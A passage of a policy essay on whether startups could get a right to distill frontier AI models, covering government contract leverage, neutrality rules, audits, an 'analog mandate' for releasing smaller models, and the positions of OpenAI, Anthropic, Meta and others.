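Sequoia's fallback relies on a more familiar government power, its leverage as a large customer before it signs a contract. An agency could require a supplier to offer training rights to approved American companies at a stated price. It could also ask for an older model's weights when a newer model replaces it, which would be close to buying a release.

This condition would work only on labs that want the contract. If a contract would earn a lab $30 million but granting the training rights would cost it $100 million in lost sales, the lab would turn the contract down, and the agency might have to use a worse model. Labs would be more likely to agree if the condition covered only older models or narrow capabilities. Agencies should also set the fee for training rights in the contract, because otherwise a lab could comply by offering them at a price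 nobody would pay.

### Whether a right to distill could be enforced

According to Interconnects, most startups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree. A legal right to distill would mainly remove a risk these developers have already accepted. It would help the startup in this example more, because its bank customer will probably ask where the model came from.

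Thompson argues that preventing distillation is nearly impossible because it consists of ordinary queries. Courts could easily enforce his proposed law by refusing to apply contract terms that ban distillation. But the law would only protect a startup's right to train on a model's answers, and would not require the lab to provide them. A lab could still frustrate distillation by hiding the model's reasoning, limiting how many requests each account may send, charging more for bulk use, or closing an account without giving a reason.

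A neutrality rule could close some of that gap. *AI Neutrality* (2026), a blueprint on Vanderbilt University's website, recommends that model providers not favor their own products or discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in price, speed or quality. The startup could then object if it got slower service than a company of the same size that wasn't training a model. The lab would reply that the two customers weren't similar, since one was building a competitor, so the law would have to specify whether that difference counts. Without a rule on this point, Thompson's proposal would probably achieve much less than he hopes.

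Sequoia's audits would rely on contracts. An auditor could count the answers a startup bought and check who received the finished model, but would have more trouble telling whether the startup had added answers from an unapproved account. Occasional cheating would matter less if the official price were reasonable, because a startup with paying customers would have little to gain from cheating.

To enforce the analog mandate, Upadhyay and colleagues propose fines, suspension of a lab's later releases, and public notices of violations, with audits by national AI safety institutes. In the United States, they would rely on the Export Control Reform Act. That act lets the government restrict the transfer of technology, but it's hard to see how it could force a company to publish a model, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law. The plan begins with a year of voluntary or subsidized releases,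 which would let regulators learn what an analog costs and whether researchers use it.

### The labs' replies and the first steps

The leading labs are likely to oppose any right to distill that they can't price. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on July 22 that OpenAI and Anthropic shared a position at odds with that of open-model advocates. Critics including David Sacks say that stricter scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), OpenAI nevertheless later signed the industry letter defending open weights, which had 235 signatories by early August.

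Sequoia's plan is compatible with both sides' statements, since the letter and Amodei both favored targeted measures against unlawful extraction. A market in training rights would help labs distinguish paying distillers from covert ones. Anthropic could start one without a new law, because its commercial terms already allow customers to train competing models with its approval. Labs would probably reply that they can lose customers even to a supervised student model. The Manhattan Institute reports that fear of distillation is one reason labs keep even their older models closed.

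Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, wants the government to leave distillation alone for now. He calls the campaign against it regulatory capture, and argues that a company with models as powerful as Anthropic says it has should be able to secure its own API. He would prefer that American companies publish strong open models. That would help the startup without forcing any company to let a competitor distill its models, but it depends on companies having a business reason to publish. Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026) points out that companies can charge for every query to a closed model, while the path to making money from open ones is "rockier".

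Some companies have voluntarily adopted parts of these ideas. Thinking Machines has published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which SmarterX describes as a plan to start with monitored API access and move toward a full release only as the evidence supports it. The plan resembles the Manhattan Institute's sequence of testing and then publishing, but it has no fixed schedule and no independent body to decide when a model is ready.

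Meta has come close to doing what the analog mandate would require with Muse Glimmer, which it distilled from Muse Spark and published about four months after Spark's launch. If Spark is about as large as the open version that Meta released in October, Glimmer, with 30 billion weights, is 3.7 percent of Spark's size, which is within the range that Upadhyay and colleagues propose. Glimmer came out somewhat later than they would allow. Its Apache 2.0 license already allows the startup to fine-tune it on code, distill it and sell the result to the bank.
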